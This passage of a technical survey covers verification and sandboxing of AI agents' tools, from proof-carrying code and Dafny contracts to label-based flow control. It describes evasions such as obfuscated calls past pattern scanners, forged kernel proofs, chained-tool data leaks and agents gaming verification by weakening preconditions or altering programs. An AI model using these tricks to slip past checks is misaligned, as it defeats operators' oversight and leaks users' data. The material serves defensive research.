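Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, a paper from Brown University, take the second option and use code analysis to make sure that no effect escapes the run-time check. They are mainly concerned with tool servers written by other people. One of their examples is a tool that writes a file, as its description promises, and also reports the size of the file to an outside service. The method has four steps:

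1. The tool's developer replaces each direct effect with a wrapped version, a small sandbox around that one operation. The wrapper takes a configuration as an extra argument and refuses anything the configuration doesn't allow.
2. A static analyser lists the tool's effects in a summary called a synopsis. It also checks that every effect goes through a wrapper and that no code can change the configuration on the way.
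3. The tool server sends the synopsis to the agent's client program when the two connect.
4. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the policy. If the call may go ahead, the client sends a configuration for that call, such as "write only inside `~/workspace`".

If the tool starts another program, that program runs in a wrapper too. Its file changes stay temporary until a check at the end, and its network traffic goes through a proxy that permits only listed domains. The client therefore no longer has to reject a tool because it contains a shell command.

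For `weekly_summary`, the agent would have to replace `open` and `requests.post` with wrapped versions. The configuration could allow reading everything in `project` except `customers.csv` and sending only to `reports.example`. The analysis then only has to show that both effects are wrapped and that the configuration reaches the wrappers unchanged. It doesn't have to determine which files the folder contains. When the loop gets to `customers.csv`, the wrapper blocks the read, and the tool stops before it sends anything. A corrected version that skips the file runs normally.

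Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on an existing Rust tool server for code editors. They recorded sessions with two Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection. Each of the three scenarios had an intended version and a harmful one. In the first, the model saved a file containing an access key in the wrong folder. In the second, the server secretly reported on its use while the developer was working on private code. In the third, the agent copied a settings file into a project and published the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, that file contained a secret key.

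| Protection | Intended versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with wrappers | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a configuration file change that the user had requested, and it let the private information leak in the other two scenarios. Code analysis alone blocked the same change because it couldn't determine where the tool would write.

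Six replayed cases show that the combination can work, but they aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. The prototype also relied on something else to supply the right policy for every call. In the third scenario, for instance, the policy had to depend on whether the settings file contained a secret.

Python would be harder to analyse than Rust. Adam and colleagues say that Rust's types and its protection of a module's internal parts help their analyser classify effects reliably. They expect an analysis of Python or JavaScript to need more caution and to reject more harmless tools. Python code can also replace the functions of a wrapper in the same process at runtime, so the analysis has to rule that out.

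*My Credentials, Please* (2026) combines the two techniques differently. Its system screens a tool server's source code for suspicious file access, then runs the server on prepared test files to check whether it returns data from outside its expected scope. If it does, the operator has firm evidence of a violation, but a clean result covers only the cases tested.

### Metere's three layers for skills

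Skills need more than an analysis of their scripts, because they also contain instructions that the model interprets. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* is a companion to *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, which defined four levels of verification for skills: unverified, declared, tested and formal. The formal level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared effects, but the earlier paper gave no method for producing one. Metere proposes three layers:

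1. A static analysis of each script *p* must show that *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D*.
2. All the model's tool calls must go through one function whose type accepts only calls for declared effects. Metere assumes that the model may request anything.
3. A solver searches for a session of up to *K* tool calls in which something changes without a matching record of a permitted action in the log.

While the agent runs, the runtime also compares the log with what actually changed. Metere's main theorem is that the skill stays within its declared effects in every session if all three layers succeed and the runtime makes this comparison.

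In the paper's example, a skill downloads a web page and summarises it. Its declaration lists network use and reading from a cache folder. The first layer detects that the skill's script also writes to that folder. The operator can then add the write to the declaration or have someone change the script. The method is probably most useful for catching this kind of mismatch between code and declaration.

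A skill that passes comes with an evidence bundle of four files, which contain the effects found in each script, the result of the type check, the result of the search, and a signed statement that ties these to the skill. When the runtime starts, it checks the signature and repeats all three layers. This arrangement comes from proof-carrying code, in which the consumer of a program checks evidence supplied by its producer. If a result differs from the one in the bundle, the runtime lowers the skill to the "declared" level.

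At the formal level, the runtime no longer requires human approval for the skill's declared irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. The companion paper already allows this at the "declared" level, where an authorised signer has only vouched for the skill. The proof therefore gives the skill no extra freedom, but it replaces the signer's judgment with a check the runtime can repeat.

A new skill written by an agent can't use this route immediately. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the runtime fixes the set of loaded skills when it starts, so adding one requires a restart. Unless the skill has an authorised signature for a higher level, it counts as unverified, and a person has to approve every irreversible action.

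### Where the proof and the code fall short

The theorem assumes a sound analyser, but the released code searches the text of scripts for patterns. It does answer ⊤ when it finds `eval` and similar constructs. But a pattern for `os.system(`, for example, doesn't match

```
getattr(os, "sys" + "tem")(command)
```

which runs the same command. The 53 tests published with the code all pass, but they check its behaviour on chosen examples and can't show that it finds every effect. Without a sound analyser, a skill can reach the formal level even though the theorem doesn't apply to it.

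Metere suggests using established tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL instead. Gu and colleagues tested these on 108 known vulnerabilities in real Python projects. Semgrep found 40.7% of them and CodeQL 31.8%. Their own analyser, PyFlow, found the most, 48.1%, although it ran out of time on 45 of the 206 program versions. Semgrep and CodeQL ran with their default rules, and tracing a vulnerability is harder than listing calls that open files or contact hosts. Rules written to find those calls could do much better. Still, Semgrep and CodeQL each missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, and neither was built to guarantee that it finds everything.

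The third layer has a problem of scale. With |*D*| declared effects, each step in a session can request one of them or something undeclared, so there are

(|*D*| + 1)ᴷ

possible traces of *K* steps. For 10 effects and 8 steps this is 11⁸, about 214 million, which a computer can search exhaustively. But Metere says that about 100 tool calls typically pass before the runtime compares the log with the world, and 11¹⁰⁰ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴. A solver can sometimes settle such a question without listing the traces, and Metere reports that the solver Z3 did so for the example skill in a few seconds. The released code has no solver and lists the traces one by one, so it can't cover 100 steps. Longer sessions depend on the runtime's comparison, which can detect an unlogged action and end the session but can't recall an email.

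The definition of containment also makes the theorem false as stated. Let Π(τ) be the set of all effects requested or carried out in a trace τ. Metere's definition requires

Π(τ) ⊆ *D*,

and explicitly counts requests that the runtime denied. Suppose the model asks to make a payment, which the skill doesn't declare. The second layer blocks the call and no money moves, but the request is in the trace, so Π(τ) ⊆ *D* is false. The proof treats "no undeclared call is carried out" as if it meant "no undeclared call is made". The repair is to count only the effects that the runtime carried out:

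Π_executed(τ) ⊆ *D*.

The first two layers support this claim if the analyser is sound and nothing can bypass the dispatch function. It is also the claim an operator needs, since a blocked payment does no harm.

Even a corrected theorem wouldn't stop the leak in `weekly_summary`. If the tool declares that it reads the project folder and sends data to the reporting host, it has no undeclared effects and can pass all three layers. Containment, like a grant, limits effects individually, regardless of their order. An operator who treated the formal level as permission to remove the monitor would leak the customer names again.

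### Commands and packages outside the analysed code

When a model follows a skill's written instructions, it often makes up its own commands. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, had one agent follow the documentation of 39 real skills in a sandbox. Only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in the documentation. Fifty (34.7%) had a kind of effect that no code block in the skill's documentation had, so scanning that code would not have predicted those effects. A different agent might behave differently, and Taneja and Weber have an interest in this result because their company makes software that checks agents' commands.

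Metere's second layer is meant for such commands, and it works well when each tool has a narrow effect. It is much less effective if the skill declares that it can start programs, because any command the model writes then falls within that declared effect.

Packages can also change after the analysis. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declare dependencies, and 99% of these leave at least one dependency's version unpinned, so the agent may install a later version than the one the analyser read. The operator can pin the versions and analyse the packages along with the tool, though the analyser will still return ⊤ for any native code in them.

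Adam and colleagues' design requires remote attestation for tool servers on other people's machines, in which special hardware on the server provides evidence that the running program is the one the analyser read. It is easier to ensure this for an agent's own tools, because the harness can store the exact file that passed the analysis and run only that file.

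## Require a proof of what the new code does

A static analyser with coarse summaries may reject a harmless tool, such as the corrected `weekly_summary`. The operator can avoid this by requiring the agent to submit a proof of what its code does. The agent then does the hard part, constructing the proof, and the operator's software only has to check it.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 this was a proposal for operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to packet filters, small programs that inspect each piece of network traffic and decide whether an application wants it. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could overwrite anything. Their scheme, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

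1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy.
2. The filter's producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the code what statement has to be true, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the filter runs with no further checks.

Under the policy for packet filters, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte working area, write only to the working area, and jump only forward in its own code, which ensured that it would finish. It also could not touch certain reserved registers.

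To turn such rules into a statement, the kernel goes through the code backwards and collects a condition for each read and write. The filter is safe if, for every possible starting state,

precondition ⇒ all the collected conditions.

The precondition is what the kernel guarantees before it calls the filter. Let *p* be the packet's address and *ℓ* its length in bytes. In simplified form, the precondition is that *ℓ* ≥ 64, and that the filter may read at *p* + *i* whenever *i* is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ *i* < *ℓ*. A read at *p* + 8 can be proved safe because 8 is a multiple of 8 and 8 < 64 ≤ *ℓ*. A read at *p* + 64 can't be proved safe from the precondition alone, because a packet of exactly 64 bytes ends just before that address. If the filter first tests that *ℓ* > 64 and reads only when the test succeeds, the read can be proved safe.

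The proof checker was about five pages of C and took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter. The proofs were about three times as long as the code. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard system, which checked every memory access at run time. An attacker gains nothing by attaching a valid proof about another program, because the kernel computes the statement to be proved from the code it received. If someone alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered filter still obeys the policy.

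The checker needs no information about the producer, so the scheme suits an untrusted model. A wrong proof wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because it only has to decide whether each step of a given proof follows from the rules, not whether a tool is safe. However, the kernel rejects a safe filter if nobody has found a proof for it. Necula and Lee regarded automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Their own theorem prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. Language models can now do much of this work, as one did for Tether's theorems.

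### Bugs in the checker

Linux has a system called eBPF for running users' programs inside the kernel. When a user loads a program, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it, so the program doesn't need to come with a proof. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the range of possible values for each number.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and may use only the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends no later than

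*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The verifier tracks the start and the length separately, each with a range of 0 to 800. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 1,600, so the verifier can't rule out a write past the end of the buffer.

*bpf*, a set of patches proposed for Linux (Sun, 2025), brings proofs back for such cases. If the verifier can't show that a condition *C* holds on a path whose conditions are *P*, a solver outside the kernel tries to refute *P* ∧ ¬*C*, and the kernel checks any refutation it finds. For the buffer program, the proof has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes.

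The checker for these proofs was about 5,000 lines of C. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it formally, they found 13 bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and for some kinds of proof step it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. Other bugs made the kernel access memory out of bounds. The team showed that an attacker could forge proofs to get unsafe programs past the safety check. The kernel uses this checker only for programs that its verifier would otherwise reject, so the bugs let in programs that unmodified Linux would have rejected.

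Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the refutation is valid. On 1,891 test certificates, it accepted every one the old checker did, plus 16 more valid ones. It also rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast. Its guarantee still depends on the correctness of the part of the verifier that states what needs proving, the team's model of the C language and of the kernel's functions, the program that prints the verified code as C, and the C compiler.

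Even a perfect checker covers only one of the stages where vulnerabilities occur. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) classifies eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. The largest group was in the runtime, where accepted programs use kernel data and functions. Fewer were in the verifier or in the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code. A compiler bug can make an accepted program do something the verifier never examined. Proof-carrying code avoids this compiler problem because the proof is about the machine code itself.

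### A contract for `weekly_summary`

Proofs about an agent's tools are usually about source code, and they start from a contract. A contract has a precondition, which must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition, which must then be true when the code finishes. In a simple case, L3M's typed programs, the type is the contract.

Let *R* be the set of files that the agent and its tools have read, and *H* the set of hosts they have sent data to. Here is a corrected `weekly_summary` with its contract, in a simplified version of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

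```
method weekly_summary(names)
  requires "customers.csv" not in R
  ensures  "customers.csv" not in R
  ensures  H is within old(H) + {"reports.example"}
{
  text := ""
  for each name in names
    invariant "customers.csv" not in R, and H = old(H)
  {
    if name != "customers.csv" { text := text + read(name) }
  }
  upload("reports.example", text)
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition, the `ensures` lines give the postcondition, and `old(H)` is the value of *H* at the start. The two library functions have their own contracts. `read(name)` adds `name` to *R* and changes nothing else, and `upload(host, text)` adds `host` to *H*.

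The precondition makes the invariant true before the loop. Each pass either skips the file or adds a name other than `customers.csv` to *R*, so the invariant stays true. The upload then adds only the reporting host to *H*, and the postcondition follows. The argument holds for every possible list of files. If the agent leaves out the `if`, the argument fails for the name `customers.csv`, and the verifier rejects the tool when the agent writes it.

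The precondition is necessary because another tool might already have copied customer data into a file that `weekly_summary` reads. The harness therefore has to confirm the precondition before each call, which it can do by checking that the two-state monitor is still "clean".

### Model calls inside a verified program

A tool may itself call a language model, for example to turn figures into a paragraph, and nobody can prove much about what a model will write. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, solve this by proving facts about the code around the call. In SEVerA, a planning model writes an agent as a Dafny program. It must wrap every model call in a contract, with a precondition Φ and a postcondition Ψ, and supply an ordinary piece of code as a fallback. The wrapped call works as follows:

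1. The program asks the model for an output and tests whether the output satisfies Ψ.
2. If it does, the program uses it.
3. If it doesn't, the program tells the model which conditions failed and asks again, up to five times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the program uses the fallback, which Dafny has already proved to satisfy Ψ.

Whatever the call returns has therefore either passed the test or come from the fallback. With θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *f*_θ for the wrapped call,

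for every θ and every input *x*, Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*_θ(*x*)).

The verifier uses these contracts to prove that the whole program meets the user's specification. Because the proof covers every θ, it still holds if developers retrain or replace the model.

One of their tasks was to add annotations, such as loop invariants, to Dafny programs so that the verifier accepts them. The contract requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which satisfies the contract but does not solve the task. On HumanEvalDafny, a benchmark of such programs, SEVerA succeeded on 97.0%, compared with 86.9% for the best competing method, and never broke the contract.

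They also tested SEVerA on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, with the small model Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Tasks completed | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C, a hand-built agent with enforced rules | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without the specification | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 52.6% | 0% |

The test set had at most 40 tasks, so SEVerA's lead over the version without the specification is about three tasks. The fallback produced the final output in 21.6% of cases, and it completes few tasks by itself. The method guarantees a result of no violations, because the tests measured violations against the same specification that the program enforces. That result is evidence that the implementation works, but not that the specification captures the airline's policy.

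SEVerA's guarantee depends on several things that Banerjee and colleagues don't prove. One is the tool that translates verified Dafny into Python for execution. Another is Dafny's verifier, which both searches for the proof and accepts it, so there is no separate proof for a five-page checker to read. The user must also supply correct contracts and axioms for the library functions. One axiom printed in the paper is false as stated. For every *x* ≤ 1 and *d*₁ ≥ *d*₂, it asserts that

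*x*^*d*₁ ≤ *x*^*d*₂.

With *x* = −1, *d*₁ = 2 and *d*₂ = 1, this gives 1 ≤ −1. The mistake is harmless in their example, where *x* is never negative. But a verifier that had both values could derive a contradiction from it and then prove anything.

Library functions in SEVerA also can't have side effects, so a tool such as `weekly_summary` would have to return its text and destination and let the harness do the upload.

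### Proofs about policies and plans

When an agent writes its tools in a language that is hard to verify, the operator can still ask for a proof about something simpler, such as the code that decides whether to allow an action. *VeriGuard*, a paper from Google (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), takes this approach.

In VeriGuard, a user describes a rule in plain language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model writes a Python function to enforce the rule, along with the function's pre- and postconditions. VeriGuard then asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatically generated tests, and uses the Nagini verifier to prove that the function meets its conditions. All of this happens before the agent starts work. Before each action, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's input and output, and the function permits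 or refuses the action.

Agent Security Bench attacks agents through prompts, memory and other routes. On average, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded when the agent used VeriGuard. Having a second model judge each action also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks reached zero before they added the proof, so the benchmark can't measure how much the proof contributes.

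The proof also doesn't cover argument extraction. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text asks for an email to `alex@example.com` and to a second person identified only by name. The expected output lists `dona@example.com` for that person, an address that appears nowhere in the text. If the real message goes to a private account, even a verified function will approve it based on the guessed address.

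*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's plan. The planning model writes a small program that states which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. Each tool has a contract, and Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. In one example, an airline's policy requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a booking, that none of its flights has been flown. A plan that looked up the booking and cancelled it if it was less than 24 hours old failed the check before the agent called any tool.

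While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules, because the model may depart from its plan and some plans still fail verification after the eight permitted retries. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations. Without it, at least 7% of runs on every benchmark had violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

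The monitor prevented most of the violations. In an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and the full system with the monitor had none. The plan mainly helped by giving the agent a permitted way to continue after a refusal.

### False contracts for new tools

Soteria's proof about a plan has the form

all tool contracts are true ⇒ every run of the plan obeys the policy.

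If one contract is false, this statement can still be true, but the operator learns nothing from it about the actual system. He and colleagues list the assumption that the contracts are true among their limitations. Their monitor tests each result against the tool's postcondition and stops the run if the test fails, since the proof is then unreliable. The test runs after the call and can detect only what the result reveals. Suppose that, under its contract, the original `weekly_summary` should read only sales files and return the word "sent". The tool uploads customer names but still passes the test because it returns "sent".

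The assumption is reasonable for an airline's cancellation tool, which developers have documented and many customers have used. It is weakest for a tool the agent has just made, because nobody has used it yet, so no failure has exposed a false contract. The contract also usually comes from the tool's description, which was written by the same model that wrote the code. If the model misunderstood the task, both contain the same mistake.

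In Shao and colleagues' example, the natural postcondition for the tool that removes personal details is "the output contains no personal details", which was false for medical records. A plan that cleans the records with this tool and then publishes them would pass Soteria's check.

For a new tool, the operator should therefore require a proof that the code satisfies its contract, as in the Dafny example above. If the code's language makes this impractical, the plan should rely only on guarantees that something else enforces, such as a monitor that blocks uploads to other hosts. People still need to check that the lowest-level functions, such as `read` and `upload`, do what their contracts state, but there are only a few of these functions, and they stay the same when the agent writes another tool.

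### Who writes the specification

A model can safely write the code, the loop invariants and the proof, because the checker rejects mistakes in any of them. In SEVerA it can even write the contracts for its own model calls. If such a contract is too weak, the verifier can't derive the user's specification from it and rejects the program. But no checker can detect a mistake in the specification, so the specification has to come from outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to edit it later.

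In VeriGuard, by contrast, a model writes both the policy function and the conditions it must meet. Suppose the model fails to account for copy recipients, so both the function and its postcondition cover only an email's main recipients. The proof succeeds, but a message copied to an outsider gets through. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user confirming that the conditions express the intended rule. VeriGuard can also run without a user, in which case it answers its own questions about ambiguities.

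In Soteria, a model drafts the rules and contracts, and people check them against the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The team still found missing and wrongly translated rules when they audited their results. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* automates more of the work. One model drafts rules from policy documents, prompts and tool descriptions, and another criticises them.

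Spending a few hours is acceptable for an airline policy that changes once a year, but not for each tool when an agent writes several a day. The packet-filter scheme avoids this repeated work because the kernel's developers wrote one policy, and every later filter had to come with a proof that it met that policy. An operator can do the same by stating one requirement in terms of files and hosts, as in the contract for `weekly_summary`, and demanding a proof that each new tool meets it.

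A valid proof of a weak specification can be worse than no proof, because people stop looking for problems. If the annotation task requires only that the final program verifies, an agent can satisfy it by changing the program. Banerjee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, did this or otherwise broke the contract in 8.1% of its outputs on HumanEvalDafny. Dafny correctly accepted some of these programs, but they were no longer the ones the user had asked about. SEVerA's contract prevents this by also comparing the final program's structure with the original's.

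The eBPF verifier checks mainly that a program uses memory safely and finishes, so programs with other faults pass. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate eBPF programs into Rust, which has stricter checks. In 115 programs, the system found and repaired 137 places where the code ignored a kernel function's return value, which may indicate an error.

Preconditions can hide a weakness too. Suppose the agent may choose the precondition for the original, leaking `weekly_summary`, and adds

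```
requires "customers.csv" not in names
```

The tool still reads every file in the list, but the verifier may now assume that the customer file isn't among them, so the postcondition follows and the proof is correct. On Friday the harness calls the tool with the real list, which includes `customers.csv`, and the tool sends out the customers' names. To prevent this, the operator has to set the precondition in advance or have the harness test it before every call. The operator can quickly find such a gap by submitting the leaking version on purpose. If that version satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak.

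## Check what tools can do in combination

Suppose every tool the reporting agent has comes with a valid proof. One tool copies files within the project folder, and its proof shows that it never sends anything off the machine. Another uploads `report.txt` to the reporting host, and its proof shows that it never opens `customers.csv`. The agent uses the first tool to copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt`, then calls the second. Both proofs are still correct, but the reporting host now has the customers' names.

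This kind of leak occurs in the GitHub scenario that Adam and colleagues tested, where a copied configuration file carries a secret key into a published project. They observed it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved. One tool copies the file and another runs the Git commands, and each call is reasonable on its own. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy could prevent the leak only through a blanket restriction, such as no network access, which users would soon turn off.

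Flaws that depend on a combination of tools are common. The testing program ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool, as Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs among published skills. They listed ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of these combinations on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and a text-matching scanner flagged 22.25% of them. After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, the team estimated that only 18.2% of the flags were real risks. With a further assumption about how the flags overlap, that comes to about 8,600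 pairs, or 4% of the total, all of which would be missed by reviewing one skill at a time.

### Why separate approval isn't enough

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three capabilities. Let *u* be reading customer data, *v* sending data out, and *f* leaking customer data, with the rule

{*u*, *v*} → *f*.

A component with only *u* or only *v* can't reach *f*, but a system that contains both can. Spera concludes that an architecture that validates its components separately has no formal guarantee for the whole. This is too strong in general, because a rule about a single effect, such as "upload only to the reporting host", holds for any combination of components that each follow it. Separate checks can also work for a rule that depends on several effects together, if each check also covers what a tool may receive from the others.

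Keeping a list of approved components can also force an operator to ban harmless pairings, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves. Suppose agent α₁ is dangerous only together with β₁, and α₂ only together with β₂. A list that permits every safe pairing must include all four agents, because α₁ is safe with β₂ and α₂ is safe with β₁. But then it also permits α₁ with β₁. The operator can make the list safe only by removing agents, which bans some harmless pairings.

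Testing every combination isn't practical. With *n* tools, there are *n*ᵏ ordered sequences of *k* calls. For 30 tools and five calls, that is

30⁵ = 24,300,000,

which would take about 281 days at one test per second. If the agent writes one more tool, the number rises to 31⁵ = 28,629,151, an increase of more than 4.3 million. These counts also ignore the arguments, and copying `customers.csv` is very different from copying a public template with the same tool.

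Checking only pairs of tools takes less work, but it misses some conflicts. Schneider and colleagues give an example of three tools that can run only in certain network zones. The first can run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, so checking pairs would not reveal that no zone allows all three.

### Labels that only accumulate

Information-flow labels avoid the enumeration because combining data never makes a label less strict. Let *T*₀ be the label of the model's context at the start, and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ the labels of everything it then receives. With ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, as in Tether, the context's label becomes

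*T* = *T*₀ ⊔ *a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *a*ₙ.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for its labels, which record who may read the data and how far to trust it, and also proves that a label can change only a finite number of times. Because only the current label matters, not the order of the earlier calls, the operator of a system with 30 tools and one label per session, either Public or Sensitive, has 60 cases to check, one for each tool under each label. Each new tool adds two cases.

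A gate that checks only the session's current label can't stop `weekly_summary` from leaking data, because the tool reads and sends within a single call. The session is still Public when the call begins, so the gate allows it and registers the read only after the data have been sent. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore check the label the call would produce, *T* ⊔ *d*, where *d* is the declared label of the data the tool will read. They check the actual result again before the model receives it, but any upload has already happened by then, so a wrong declaration can still cause a leak. Tether doesn't need the declaration because it traces the read and the upload as separate events.

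### Permissions that only narrow

A label such as Sensitive can't express that data may go to the payroll service but not to the reporting host. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, instead attach to each piece of data a list of the places it may still go. If a tool *t* makes output *y* from inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, the output's list is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

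where Pass(*t*) is a limit set for that tool. Suppose `customers.csv` may go only to the user's screen, and a public template may go to the screen or the reporting host. A report made from both may go only to the screen. An intersection can't contain anything that one of its parts lacks, so by induction no chain of tools can send data anywhere that its sources didn't permit. Grants for child agents narrow in the same way, but these limits belong to the data and apply whichever agent holds them.

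Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Depending on the model, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. In some of the attacks that succeeded despite ChainCaps, the agent wrote a script and ran it later, which is also how many agents make tools. ChainCaps can't fully observe what such a script does because it checks traffic between the agent and its tool servers.

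The protection also depends on each tool's manifest, which describes what data the tool reads and where it can send that data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and half of the harmless tasks failed. For a tool the agent has just written, the operator should therefore base the manifest on code analysis or observed system calls rather than the agent's own description.

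### Contracts between tools

Contracts can also connect tools to each other. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a tool's precondition is called its assumption and its postcondition its guarantee. Tool *b* can safely follow tool *a* if

guarantee of *a* ⇒ assumption of *b*.

Suppose the upload tool's contract assumes that `report.txt` contains no customer data. A tool that builds the report from sales figures can guarantee this. The copying tool can't guarantee it when the source is `customers.csv`, so the proof fails for copying followed by uploading. Each contract must also list everything its tool may change. Otherwise, a third tool could run between the other two and overwrite the report undetected.

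Comparing every guarantee with every assumption would take *n*² checks for *n* tools. The usual way to avoid this is to choose one invariant *I* that every tool assumes and guarantees. Each new tool then needs only one proof, and *I* holds after any sequence of calls. The Dafny contract for `weekly_summary` does this, using "`customers.csv` has not been read" as both precondition and postcondition. A tool that reads the file can't satisfy this contract, so the harness must either refuse to run it or block all later uploads.

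*ToolGate* (2026) applies contracts while the agent runs. It removes every tool whose precondition is false in the current state and updates the state only with results that satisfy the tool's postcondition. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the assumption concerns the agent's surroundings. For example, the agent guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If that service is wrong, the agent can satisfy its contract and still refund too much.

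How reliable a contract is depends on how it is enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement for programs that call a model. An instruction in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or hidden text overrides it. A check in code fails only if the check has a bug. A limit can't fail if the program has no way to break it, for example because the developer never gave the model the tool it would need.

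Someone also has to write the contracts. *Contract2Tool* (2026) studies whether software can learn them from observable evidence about the tools. Learned contracts may help an agent choose its next tool, but a record of past calls can't prove that a tool will never behave differently.

### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft combine accumulating labels with narrowing permissions in the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC). (Their first author is Chris Schneider, not the Fred Schneider who studied enforceable policies.) Every tool has a security policy, and at the start of a session DSCC merges the policies of all the requested tools:

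| Part of a tool's policy | Value after merging |
|---|---|
| named security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | the strictest setting of any tool that lists the control |
| sensitivity of its data: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | the highest level |
| ban on sending data outside | applies if any tool has it |
| permitted network zones | only the zones that all tools share |
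| maximum session length | the shortest |

Each policy also records whether the tool can send data out. DSCC rejects the session if the tools have no zone in common. It also rejects a session that includes an outbound tool if a ban applies or if any tool handles Confidential or Restricted data. Internal data also leads to rejection if a control on data leaving the organisation is set to "deny". In clearance mode, the default, all tools must also have the same sensitivity level. The alternative, taint mode, drops this requirement.

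Merging uses only maximums, minimums and intersections, so adding a tool can never loosen any part of the merged policy. Schneider and colleagues call this the monotonicity invariant. A reviewer can therefore merge a new tool's policy into the existing result without going through the old tools again.

The second phase runs during the session, because a tool that may open Confidential files might open only public ones. DSCC keeps a sensitivity level *C* and a flag φ for the ban on sending data outside. When the agent opens a resource with level *C*ᵣ and flag φᵣ, DSCC sets

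*C* ← max(*C*, *C*ᵣ) and φ ← max(φ, φᵣ).

In one example, an agent queries employees' salaries, which are Confidential and subject to the ban. When it then tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session.

For the first phase, Schneider and colleagues used a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and tested every pair and triple of policies:

| | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
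|---|---|---|
| Pairs blocked, of 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples blocked, of 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These rates depend on the catalogue, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge, and don't measure how many attacks DSCC stops. For these 16 policies, the taint-mode results match a simple rule against combining an outbound tool with a tool that handles non-public data. The evidence for the second phase is three worked scenarios.

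The restriction would severely limit the reporting agent. If its file reader's policy covers Confidential data, DSCC refuses any session that also includes the upload tool, even if the agent only needs to upload a public report. The operator would have to split the work into separate sessions, or assign the file reader a lower level and rely on the second phase.

### Flows that tightening doesn't catch

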